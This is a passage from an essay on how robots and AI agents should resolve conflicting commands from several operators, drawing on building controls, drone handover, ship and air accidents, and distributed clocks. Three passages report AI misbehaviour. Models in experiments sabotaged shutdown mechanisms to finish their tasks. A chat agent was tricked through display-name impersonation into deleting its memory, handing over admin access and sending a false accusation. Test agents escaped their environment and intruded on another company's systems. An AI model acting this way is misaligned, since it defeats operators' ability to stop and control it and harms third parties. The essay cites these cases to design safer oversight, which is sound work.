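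| Migration between two records | The balances would be right, but the deletion would still be due | Start no new record and cancel the deletion | 0.5 seconds |
| Migration between two writes | One balance would appear twice | Finish or undo that record, then cancel the deletion | 0.5 seconds |

A reasonable time limit for finishing a step depends on the harm of continuing and the harm of stopping. Let h be the harm per second if the agent keeps working after the halt command, and C the one-off harm of stopping it mid-step. Finishing is the better choice only if it takes less than C / h seconds.

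Suppose the team lead halted the migration because the agent was copying the wrong balances. Each bad record takes a minute to repair, and the agent copies 50 a second, so h is 50 minutes of repair work per second. If tracing a half-written record takes 30 minutes, C / h is 0.6 seconds. That is enough time to finish one record but far too little to finish the migration.

The fallback needs as much thought as the safe state. Cutting the power after two seconds is reasonable for a robot in a clear aisle. In a chemical plant, it could cause the release that the shutdown sequence is meant to prevent, so plants have relief valves and physical containment in case the automatic shutdown fails. Some situations also vary too much for a table to cover. Where to stop a smoke-filled train depends on the distance to the next platform and how fast the smoke is spreading, so the railway leaves the choice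 to the driver.

### Whether "finish first" becomes an excuse

If an agent is allowed to finish something before it stops, it can always delay stopping by claiming that it hasn't finished. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete their assigned task, in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most became more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

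The scenarios were artificial, and models often suspect that they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks that Perez also cites, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time, among the lowest rates for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. Even so, that rate is far too high to leave halting to the agent's own judgement.

People have the same weakness. A pilot whose landing approach is unstable should abandon it and go around, but Perez cites a study finding that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. The pilots know the rule and can follow it, but they are close to finishing.

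These findings are a good reason not to tell an agent to "stop when it is safe to do so", since that lets the agent decide what counts as safe and when it has finished. Under the repaired rule, the agent decides neither, because the designer lists the permitted actions and ordinary software runs the clock. A language model can only request an action, which the harness around it carries out or refuses. After a halt, the harness can accept the one write that completes the current record and refuse everything else, whatever reasons the model gives for continuing. In the migration, an agent that tried to abuse the rule would gain at most half a second.

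Designers should be more wary of longer limits, because an agent with ten minutes to wind down may be able to do a good deal of harm while taking only permitted actions. They should try to shorten the limit by breaking the work into smaller steps, each ending in a safe state. For example, an agent that copies customer records one at a time can have a limit of half a second, while one that copies them in batches of 30,000 would need at least ten minutes.

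The rule can still fail if the arbiter mistakes one phase for another. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, which staff attributed to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A warehouse robot could similarly mistake the pressure of Ana's body for a snagged pallet. When its sensor readings are ambiguous, it should brake, call for help and leave the manual release working, so that Ana or Ben can free her even if the robot has misjudged what it hit.

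## Letting the highest-ranked operator win

A ventilation fan has no setting that is always safe. Switching it off is harmless on most days, but during a fire the fan may be keeping smoke out of the stairs. A rule that favours the least activity doesn't help much with equipment like this, and building controls instead let the highest-ranked operator win.

### The BACnet priority array

BACnet, a standard published by the American engineering society ASHRAE, lets the fans, pumps, thermostats and control software in a building exchange commands. It ranks commands by a fixed number of priorities "assigned to command-issuing entities". The OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* summarises the scheme. A fan's on/off setting, for example, can have a *priority array* of 16 levels, with level 1 the highest. Each level holds one command or nothing, and the fan follows the command at the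 highest occupied level. If all 16 are empty, the fan uses a default setting.

According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a writer withdraws, or *relinquishes*, a command by writing an empty value to the same level. The next occupied level down then takes effect. A command without a stated level goes to level 16, which has been the default in ASHRAE's standard since at least the 2004 edition.

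The OPC Foundation names three typical writers: a schedule program, a facility manager and a service technician. Suppose they write to levels 16, 8 and 7 of a fan's array, and the default is off.

| Time | What happens | Level 7 (technician) | Level 8 (manager) | Level 16 (schedule) | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Nobody has written anything | – | – | – | Off (default) |
| 07:00 | The schedule turns the fan on | – | – | On | On |
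| 09:00 | The technician turns it off to look for a fault | Off | – | On | Off |
| 10:00 | The manager finds the office stuffy and turns it on | Off | On | On | Off |
| 18:00 | The schedule turns it off for the night | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 18:30 | The technician relinquishes | – | On | Off | On |
| 18:40 | The manager relinquishes | – | – | Off | Off |

The fan starts at 18:30 because of a command the manager gave more than eight hours earlier and has probably forgotten. Withdrawing a high-ranking command can therefore activate an old one, which would be dangerous if the technician's hand were still near the blades.

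The three writers can write their commands in any order and leave the same array, so arrival order matters no more than it does under the most-conservative-wins rule. Separate levels also make withdrawal simple, because the technician's withdrawal clears only the technician's level, whatever the other two have done in the meantime.

Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* lists level 1 as manual life safety, level 2 as automatic life safety, level 5 as critical equipment control, level 6 as minimum on/off time and level 8 as the manual operator. The other eleven levels are available for other uses. Most of the named levels refer to purposes rather than job titles, so a caretaker's smoke-control switch at level 1 would outrank the facility manager's ordinary command at level 8, even if the caretaker works for the manager.

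Halt commands are ranked like any others. Level 6, which protects equipment from frequent switching, outranks manual commands at level 8, so a pump may keep running for a while after someone turns it off by hand.

### Passing control between stations

With a priority array, every operator can write a command, and the one with the highest priority takes effect. Drone operators more often let one ground station hold control at a time, and the others must request it or seize it.

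MAVLink is a protocol for commanding drones. MAVLink's *Dialect*, a set of draft messages that developers should not yet use in production, describes a handover in which one station at a time owns the drone:

1. The drone announces about once a second which station is in control.
2. Another station requests control. If nobody holds it, or the holder has allowed takeovers, the drone grants the request.
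3. Otherwise the drone refuses and notifies the holder, who can release control or allow a takeover.
4. If the holder allows a takeover, the other station has ten seconds to claim control before the holder withdraws the offer.

Under the draft, the two pilots are also supposed to agree on a safe handover between themselves, outside the protocol. Until they do, the second station can request control, but the drone rejects any other command from it that would change the drone's flight, including a halt. If Ben sees a drone flying towards a crane at 10 metres per second while Chi has control, and Chi takes five seconds to respond, the drone travels another 50 metres. The draft also has a less strict mode, in which several stations can send most commands and only special functions, such as manual flying, are reserved for one station.

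Seizing control is faster. In FlytBase's *Drone Access Control*, an operator clicks "Take Control" during a flight, then confirms, and the other operators see who now has the drone. But two operators with equal access could keep taking control from each other.

Confusion over which station has control can be deadly. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* traces the accident to an order at 5:19 a.m. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, and had a second sailor, the lee helmsman, take over the throttles at another console. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman, who could no longer move the rudder, reported a loss of steering.

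The crew had also uncoupled the two throttles without realising it. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller, and the ship turned harder to port. Three minutes later, a sailor at a third station in the stern took control. The rudder setting there was already 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left. Several more transfers of control followed, and the ships collided about five minutes after the captain's first order.

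The steering had worked the whole time. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that the crew was steering in a backup mode without the usual safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control. According to the board's findings, which PassageMaker reprints, pressing an emergency button on the bridge would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision. Everyone on the bridge knew who was in command, but the crew did not know which console controlled the rudder.

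A border-patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006 after a similar mistake. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles, either of which could fly the aircraft. The same lever worked the fuel valve on the console in control and the camera on the other. When the first console froze, the pilot switched to the second but skipped the checklist step of matching the levers first. The second console's lever was in its usual position for the camera, which shut off the engine's fuel when that console took control. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

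In both accidents, a station's existing settings took effect as soon as it gained control, so the handover acted as a command that nobody intended to give. One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block transfers while the levers were in different positions. A warehouse robot has a simpler remedy. It can usually stop safely during a handover, ignore the position of the new operator's joystick and wait for a new command.

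### Checking who is speaking

Ranking operators does little good if a sender can claim a rank it doesn't have. The sender of a BACnet command sets the command's priority level in the message, and Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* points out that any device can write to the writable properties of another. Without further checks, a compromised thermostat could issue commands at the level meant for fire safety. On its own platform, Siemens limits the priority levels a user can write at based on that user's privileges.

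BACnet also has one property that can store the source of each command in the array and another that can store its time (ASHRAE, 2024). But the source is a device or an object on a device, so if Ben and Chi share a workstation, the record may not distinguish them.

A software agent may be able to identify an operator only by a name in a chat window. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the display-name impersonation mentioned earlier. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested language-model agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual computers. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. An experimenter with no authority over Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The experimenter then changed their display name on the chat platform Discord to "Chris". Ash refused again, because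 the account's permanent user ID had not changed.

The experimenter then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and this time it accepted the experimenter as its owner. It began preparing to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the experimenter reassign administrative access. In a later test, an experimenter used the same trick to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to its whole mailing list.

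In another of the experiments, obedience to the owner protected Ash. A researcher who didn't own the agent pressed it to leave its own Discord server, and it spent more than an hour promising to go. When the real Chris told it that it could remove anyone who wanted Ash out, it immediately agreed to stay. Ash followed the same ranking in both cases, but only in this one was the person it treated as its owner really Chris. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

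Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This would partly solve the problem on Discord, but an agent that also takes commands by email needs an equally reliable identifier there. The agents in the study could also edit their own instructions, so it would be safer for the harness to check the ID and label each message with the sender's rank.

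### Ranks for each kind of command, and ties

A single rank per person is too crude. Chi can see where every robot is and so is best placed to choose their routes, while Ana can judge whether the robot beside her is hurting someone. An arbiter can give Chi the highest rank for routes without letting Chi overrule a halt. BACnet's levels allow something similar, since one person can use several of them for different purposes.

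Conflicts between operators of equal rank need a further rule. Suppose Ben and another supervisor, Dev, both write at level 8 of a priority array. Ben orders a halt, and then Dev, who hasn't heard about it, orders the robot to continue. The level can hold only one command, so Dev's replaces Ben's. The array therefore follows the recency rule among equals. If Dev then relinquishes, the level becomes empty, and Ben's halt does not return even though nobody withdrew it.

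The fix is to give each operator a separate slot within the level and settle ties by the most-conservative-wins rule. Ben's "halt" then overrides Dev's "continue" and stays in force if Dev withdraws. If they order the robot to move in different directions, it stands still while they talk. If standing still would be dangerous, the designer can make one of them senior for the shift.

### When the senior operator knows least

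In the warehouse, Chi has the highest rank, so the robot keeps pushing against Ana. The robot stores Ben's halt and Ana's order to reverse below Chi's command, but neither has any effect. Chi would have to withdraw before Ben's halt could apply, and Ben would also have to withdraw before the robot obeyed Ana, whose need is the most urgent.

A designer might reply that Chi is usually right. Suppose Chi correctly judges whether the robot should stop 90 per cent of the time, Ana does so 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

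- Chi is right and Ana is wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Ana is right and Chi is wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

Chi is right in about 32 per cent of their disagreements (0.045 / 0.14), but the rank rule follows Chi in all of them. An operator who is right nine times in ten can still be wrong in about two-thirds of the conflicts an arbiter has to settle, because those conflicts exclude the cases in which both operators are right. The case for following Chi is weaker still if a missed stop does more harm than a needless one.

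Rank works better when the senior operator knows more. If two robots meet in a narrow aisle and the workers beside them each order the other robot to back up, Chi, the senior operator, can see which one has room behind it. The most-conservative-wins rule would leave the robots facing each other. Rank also makes somebody answerable for the result, because a log can show which command prevailed and which account sent it. An intersection of several commands can produce an action that nobody ordered.

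This rule also gives some protection against intruders, since someone who steals Ana's account cannot use it to override Chi. But Chi's account becomes a much more valuable target, because whoever steals it can override everyone, as the impostor did with Ash.

Senior operators may also be absent. If Chi orders the robot to continue and then goes home, the order may stay in force all night. Under MAVLink's draft, the drone enters a failsafe mode when every station in control has disconnected, but a station can stay connected with nobody at it. An override should therefore expire unless its sender renews it.

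An organisation can be absent in the same way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. If only the agents' owner had been allowed to stop them, Hugging Face would have had to wait for OpenAI, which didn't yet know the agents were its own.

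Even a senior operator who is present may lack the relevant knowledge or discount other people's. Before the McCain collision, the captain chose to let more sailors rest instead of posting the extra crew that Navy policy required in such waters, although the ship's navigator, operations officer and executive officer had all raised the matter. The Navy's report, quoted by WBGO (2017), also found that the most senior officer responsible for the relevant training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles.

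### Ranking everything except halts

Rank is most useful for deciding where an agent should go, but relying on it is most dangerous when the question is whether the agent should stop. One compromise is to let the highest-ranked operator win on overrides and restarts but have the agent obey a halt from any operator.

This rule works when all three operators speak. Ben's halt overrides Chi's "continue", and if the designer has defined halting as moving to a safe state, the robot backs away from Ana and holds its position.

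But suppose Ben says nothing. Ana's "reverse" is an override, and overrides are settled by rank, so the robot obeys Chi and keeps pushing. Shouting "halt" would have worked better, but that is a lot to expect of someone in Ana's position. The arbiter should therefore treat an override that contradicts the agent's current action as including a halt. Ana's order then stops the push and triggers the release, though the robot needs Chi's agreement to go any further. The drawback is more needless stops, since a worker who says "go left" will halt a robot that Chi wants to go straight on.

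The compromise also lets designers match identity checks to the damage a false command could do. The shutdown was the only halt among the impostor's orders to Ash, and Chris could have restarted the agent afterwards, so checking the user ID is probably enough for that command. Deleting the agent's memory is much harder to undo, and reassigning administrative access changes the operators' ranks, so both should need confirmation through a second channel that an impostor is unlikely to control.

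Ships and aircraft benefit less, because they often have no safe state they can reach quickly. The McCain's captain ordered the ship to slow, but the throttles were uncoupled, so the order made the turn worse. A moving vessel needs someone in control at all times, so its crew needs a reliable way to return control to one known station. The McCain's emergency button would have done this, but nobody pressed it.

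Restarts are the weakest part of the compromise. If rank alone decides them, Chi can order the robot forward again two seconds after Ben halts it, while Ana is still against the rack. Chi's rank is a good reason to let Chi decide whether the job is worth resuming, but it doesn't mean Chi knows whether Ana is clear of the robot. Someone who can see her should have to confirm that before the robot restarts.

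## Letting the nearest operator win

The reason for the proximity rule is that the person nearest a machine often sees most of what it is doing and usually has the most to lose from a bad decision. In the warehouse, the rule frees Ana at once. She can see whether she is clear of the robot, and she is the one who gets hurt if somebody guesses wrong.

The person most in danger isn't always the one with the best view. A worker with their back to a robot is exposed to it but can't see it, while someone watching from a gantry may see everything and be in no danger.

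### The person holding the pendant

Factories apply a version of the rule when a worker teaches a robot arm a new task. The worker uses a *teach pendant*, which ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* defines as a hand-held control station that can program, move or actuate a robot. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the worker may be within the arm's reach and must have control of the arm and the equipment around it. The manual's term for this is a *single point of control*, which means that while one source controls the robot's motion, no other can start the robot or override that control.

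Arms made by Universal Robots enforce this with two modes. *Operation modes*, part of the documentation for the open-source robotics project ROS, explains that the pendant is the single point of control in *local* mode, while in *remote* mode it is locked and can't start any motion. The robot therefore never has to choose between a pendant command and a remote one. Remote software can also check which mode the robot is in, according to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, so a remote operator can find out why the arm is ignoring commands.

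Halts are an exception to the rule that the nearest operator wins. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) describes a "superior stop" input that works in both manual and automatic mode, so equipment connected to it can stop an arm that somebody is moving with the pendant.

The pendant also stops the arm when the worker's input ceases. It often includes an *enabling device*, a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may do either. OSHA gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second in this mode. If the worker takes half a second to react, an arm moving at that speed travels 12.5 centimetres before the switch changes position, plus its braking distance.

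Holding the pendant is a good test of who is in charge as long as there is only one such device. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* tells users not to operate its "Robot Stick" and a teach pendant at the same time in local control, which leaves users to prevent the conflict. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* allows one external enabling device alongside the pendant, but the safety system does not support more than one, so if three people have to work within the arm's reach, one of them will have no enabling switch to release.

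Two controls can also be set to different modes. Universal Robots (2021) warned customers that, with two versions of its software, an arm could move unexpectedly if a worker used the pendant to switch to manual while an external selector was set to automatic. The risk arose only if no protective device, such as a light curtain, was connected. The worker would have had good reason to think the arm was under local control.

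A single point of control needn't be the one nearest the robot. In a Denso manual, *"Single point of control" function* describes a setting that lets only one device start the robot. The installer can choose the pendant or an external device. Either choice prevents conflicting starts, but only the pendant favours the person beside the arm.

The standards now give this subject more prominence. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers complete robot installations, has a section on local control, remote control and single point of control, which the safety-switch maker IDEC lists as an addition since the previous edition. But both parts of the standard exclude hazards caused by mobile platforms driving. If the warehouse robot carries an arm, they cover the arm's movements but not the driving that pinned Ana.

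### Stop buttons within reach

The nearest person needs a way to act on what they know. IDEC's *ISO13850* quotes the emergency-stop standard's rules on where to put the buttons. Each control station needs one unless the risk assessment shows otherwise, and the assessment also determines where else they should go, such as entrances, exits and places where people load the machine. A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. It should carry no text or symbols because, IDEC explains, a label people can't read might make them hesitate.

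These rules suit fixed machinery better than a robot that can trap someone anywhere. If the warehouse robot's only button is on its back, Ana can't reach it. A button on each side would help, though the standard also advises keeping buttons away from busy areas where people might knock them.

The nearest button may also be the wrong one, because some buttons stop only one section of a line. The standard therefore requires that people be able to identify each button's span of control from where they would press it. Otherwise, a worker caught in a conveyor might press the nearest red button and find that it stops only the packing machine.

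An unplugged pendant is a worse hazard because its red button is still there but does nothing. The standard requires at least one working button to be permanently available on the machine. The designer must also take at least one measure to prevent confusion: a button that changes colour when active, a cover over inactive buttons, or proper storage for detached pendants.

### Seeing from a distance

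Requirements in European law often depend more on what operators can see than on where they stand. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, an operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone. If that is impossible, the machine must not be able to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and enough time to leave or prevent the start. The regulation also provides for restricting control to particular locations where necessary.

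It is stricter about remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III lets them only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Chi doesn't meet these conditions, because Chi sees only that the robot has stopped making progress. A good camera view might be enough for Chi to meet them, even from another city.

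Read literally, the section would also prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine remotely when the camera fails. The danger is smaller than it sounds, because the machine may not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A robot that stops whenever it loses the video link would avoid the problem.

The regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its own safety functions even while a remote supervisor is giving it orders. Aviation gave onboard equipment similar priority after two aircraft collided.

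### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and the same air traffic centre in Zurich controlled both.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft by their transponders. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, and the two aircraft's systems coordinate to keep their advisories compatible. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what followed.

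| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot starts down, and the Boeing's follows about two seconds later |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller "is guiding us down" |
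| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again says "climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

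All 71 people died. With no halt possible, the Tupolev's crew had only seconds to choose between two opposite overrides.

The controller was working alone while a colleague rested. BFU found that management had tolerated this night-time practice for years. AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the main telephone line was out of order, and that the controller had been trying to reach another airport's tower on a reserve line until two minutes before the collision. The ground system's automatic conflict warning was also out of service. According to BFU, the controller should have given the first instruction at least 90 seconds before impact, about twice as early as it was given.

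Yet the order to descend would probably have worked by itself. The Tupolev lost about 1,110 feet after receiving it, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS advisories would have worked too. Suppose the Tupolev had ignored everyone and stayed level, and the Boeing had descended no faster than the 1,500 feet per minute it reached after its first advisory. Allowing 12 seconds to reach that rate, the Boeing would have been about 700 feet lower when their paths crossed. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, the gap would have been larger.

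The planes collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Both crews needed to have learned the same rule for such a conflict beforehand, and they hadn't. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American regulations told pilots to follow TCAS, while the international rules didn't address the conflict. BFU found the international, national and company rules incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first.

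A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions. A trainee controller's instruction contradicted a TCAS advisory, and two airliners carrying a total of 677 people missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

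BFU's analysis, quoted on a pilots' forum in *Investigation Report May 2004*, explains why crews should follow the advisory immediately and then report it, rather than first trying to settle the disagreement with the controller. Discussion uses up the time left for the manoeuvre, and the system depends on every crew complying. Reporting the advisory also lets the controller stop issuing instructions that contradict it.

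People don't always follow clear rules. Squawk7777 (2013), posting on the same forum, reproduces Swiss findings on a 2011 near-collision close to Bern. One crew began to follow its TCAS advisory, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

Physical distance explains little of the Überlingen collision, so the accident is weak evidence for letting the nearest operator win. The Tupolev's crew were as close to the danger as their TCAS unit, but they struggled to judge it by eye in the dark. The navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them. The controller told them it was on their right when it was on their left.

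TCAS had better grounds for priority because its advisory was newer than the controller's first order and fitted what the other aircraft was being told to do. When the controller repeated the order, the Boeing had already begun to descend, but its crew didn't report this until 16 seconds later. Priority should depend on having current information about the hazard, and being close is only one way to get it. A ground system hundreds of kilometres away would have deserved the same priority if it had the same live measurements and a direct link to both aircraft.

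### Metres, sight and responsibility

A designer who wants the warehouse robot to obey the nearest operator has to define "nearest". Distance in metres is the easiest definition to program, but measurement errors can make the robot choose the wrong person. Suppose Ana is 1 metre from the robot and another worker is 1.3 metres away, and each position reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The difference between the readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.42 metres, and the robot picks the wrong person about 24 per cent of the time. If it takes new readings every second, it could keep switching between the two.

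The robot's own movement causes more trouble. If it drives at 1.5 metres per second past workers standing 3 metres apart, a different worker becomes the nearest every two seconds. One worker's override might lapse before the robot finishes carrying it out. Pendants avoid both problems, because a worker either holds one or doesn't.

The nearest operator also may not be able to see the robot. A solid rack could block the view of a worker 80 centimetres away, while Ben has a clear view from 20 metres. Line of sight is a better test, provided the operator can see the relevant side of the robot. If someone is crouching behind the robot, Ben may notice them when Ana can't. Under a proximity rule, the robot would obey Ana's order to reverse, ignore Ben's halt, and injure the person behind it.

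For a software agent, a more useful definition of nearness is responsibility for whatever the agent's next action will affect. An arbiter could apply it in four steps:

1. List the records or systems that the next action would change.
2. Look up, in a register prepared beforehand, who is responsible for each one and whose applications depend on it.
3. Give those people's commands priority, but only for the items they are connected with.
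4. If they disagree about the same item, make no further changes to it until they have talked.

Suppose the engineer runs the invoicing application, which still depends on the old database layout. The engineer's order to undo the migration then takes priority for the billing records, but the agent can keep copying unrelated records. This is more precise than the rank rule, under which the head of operations decides everything.

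It also shows why ownership alone is too narrow a test. The database team may own the billing records without knowing that invoices have stopped going out. By the same reasoning as at Überlingen, an engineer watching live errors has a better claim to be obeyed than a registered owner who is on holiday. The register should therefore name whoever is on call and be updated regularly.

Even then, an operator who is near one problem may not see another. If the customer-support application has already switched to the new layout, undoing the migration will repair invoicing but break support, and the engineer can see only the invoicing problem. The arbiter should check the register before undoing anything, and leave the shared records as they are if the support team objects.

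### When the nearest operator is wrong

The nearest operator may not understand what a command will do. The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic stood beside the locomotive without realising that shutting it down could set the train rolling. A new worker beside a warehouse robot may likewise order it to reverse without realising that its raised load will tip. Designers can let anyone nearby halt the robot, as with a public stop button, but accept overrides only from operators trained to give them. If the nearest person isn't trained, the arbiter should skip to the nearest person who is.

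An intruder can also lie about being near. If the robot relies on a location sent by a phone app, anyone who can alter the app's message can appear to be standing beside the robot. Measuring signal strength is little better, because a stronger transmitter seems closer. A safer method is to send the operator's device an unpredictable challenge and time the reply. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so the round trip to a device 3 metres away takes at least 20 nanoseconds. Relaying the signal from farther away only adds delay. Timing the reply doesn't show who is holding the device, so the arbiter still needs the same identity checks as the rank rule.

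A physical button on the robot avoids relying on an operator's claim to be nearby, since pressing it normally requires being there. For a software agent, the arbiter should check its own register to see who is responsible for the failing application rather than accept the sender's word.

The hardest case for the rule is a hazard that only the remote operator can see. Suppose Ana is steering her robot out of an aisle in local mode when Chi, the remote operator, sees on camera a second robot coming round the corner. Ana has the better view of her own robot, and if Chi took over its controls, Chi might drive it into her while avoiding the collision. Under the arrangement used for robot arms, Chi can halt Ana's robot but can't move it. That is usually enough, unless halting leaves Ana in the second robot's path. In that case Chi should warn her and halt the second robot, which nobody else is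 controlling.

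## Letting the latest command win

If Ana is steering a robot and says "left" and then "no, right", the robot should go right. The recency rule gives that result, and it is nearly always correct for a single operator, who knows about the first command and has presumably decided to replace it.

Open-RMF, an open-source program that coordinates fleets of robots, lets the latest command win. In the forum thread *Handling Overlapping Navigation Commands in RMF*, osama-z-salah (2024) asked what a robot should do if a new navigation command arrives while it is carrying out an old one. osama-z-salah's own program made each new command wait until the robot had finished the last. A maintainer, mxgrey, replied that the robot should drop the old command and start the new one as soon as possible. If the robot is doing something it cannot stop partway, such as docking with a load or entering a lift, it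 should finish that first and then ask for a new plan.

A standard ROS component uses the same rule. It allows only one active goal at a time, and a goal with a later timestamp replaces an earlier one, according to ROS's *actionlib.simple_action_server Namespace Reference* (2025).

AI agents now face the same question, because the latest programming harnesses let a user "steer" an agent with extra input while it is reasoning (*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, 2026). In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues interrupted agents partway through 165 web tasks and scored them on what the user finally wanted. When the user corrected a mistaken request, most models scored close to zero if they never received the correction. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded more than half the time within about 15 actions of receiving it. In other tasks the user only added a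 requirement, and the rest of the request still applied. The latest command should therefore override an earlier one only where the two conflict. Models may not do this by default, since *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that they usually follow the first of two conflicting lines in one message.

### A later command from somebody else

With several operators, a later command no longer shows that anyone has changed their mind. Two seconds after Ben orders the robot to halt, Chi may order it to continue without knowing that Ben has spoken. Open-RMF avoids this problem because the fleet software sends all the navigation commands, so in effect the robot has one operator.

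The newest command may also be based on old information. If Chi's camera picture is five seconds behind, Ben's halt is based on a view of the robot three seconds more recent than Chi's, even though Ben spoke first. The recency rule would also have favoured the controller at Überlingen, whose repeated order came after the first TCAS advisory but was based on older information.

The rule lets any operator correct a mistake at once, including a needless stop. But it also lets any operator undo a justified stop, which European machinery law forbids while the machine is still braking.

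### Happened-before and concurrent commands

"Latest" may not even have a definite meaning. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defines when one event *happened before* another without using clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* in any of these cases:

1. Both occurred in the same process, such as one operator's device, and *a* came first.
2. *a* was the sending of a message and *b* was its receipt.
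3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If neither event happened before the other, they are *concurrent*. In effect, *a* happened before *b* if *a* could have influenced *b*.

Suppose Ben's halt command appears on Chi's screen and Chi then orders the robot to continue. Ben's command happened before Chi's. If Chi instead sends the order before Ben's command appears on the screen, the two commands are concurrent, even if a perfect clock would show that Ben sent his a second earlier.

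Now suppose all three operators send commands within about a tenth of a second. Each device timestamps its command with its own clock, which may be up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow. The arrival times in the table assume that the clocks are right, which the robot cannot verify.

| Operator and command | Timestamp | Delay | Arrival | True sending time could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: reverse | 0 ms | 120 ms | 120 ms | −50 to 50 ms |
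| Ben: halt | 60 ms | 15 ms | 75 ms | 10 to 110 ms |
| Chi: continue | 90 ms | 20 ms | 110 ms | 40 to 140 ms |

A robot that goes by timestamps ends up pushing forward, because Chi's command has the latest timestamp. If it goes by arrival order instead, it obeys Ben for 35 milliseconds and Chi for 10, then reverses because Ana's command arrives last.

The timestamps don't establish the order in which the commands were sent, because one clock may be 50 milliseconds fast and another 50 slow, a difference of 100, and the widest gap between any two timestamps is only 90. The three ranges in the last column overlap between 40 and 50 milliseconds, so all three operators may have sent their commands in that interval, in any order. The arrival times don't establish the order either, because it's unknown how long each message took.

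More accurate clocks would help, but they would need regular synchronisation. Chi's command came 30 milliseconds after Ben's, so each clock would have to be accurate to better than 15 milliseconds to show which came first. Lamport puts the error in the rate of a typical crystal-controlled clock at no more than one part in a million, which can still add up to 86 milliseconds in a day.

Even a perfect ordering of the commands would help little here. If people need at least 200 milliseconds to notice a command and respond to it, none of the three was responding to another. Chi's command came last by accident, so we can't tell from the order whether Chi had considered Ben's halt.

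Lamport also derives how closely physical clocks must agree to put connected events in the right order. Let ε be the largest disagreement between two clocks, κ the largest error in their rates, and μ the shortest time in which an event in one place can influence an event in another. The clocks are good enough if

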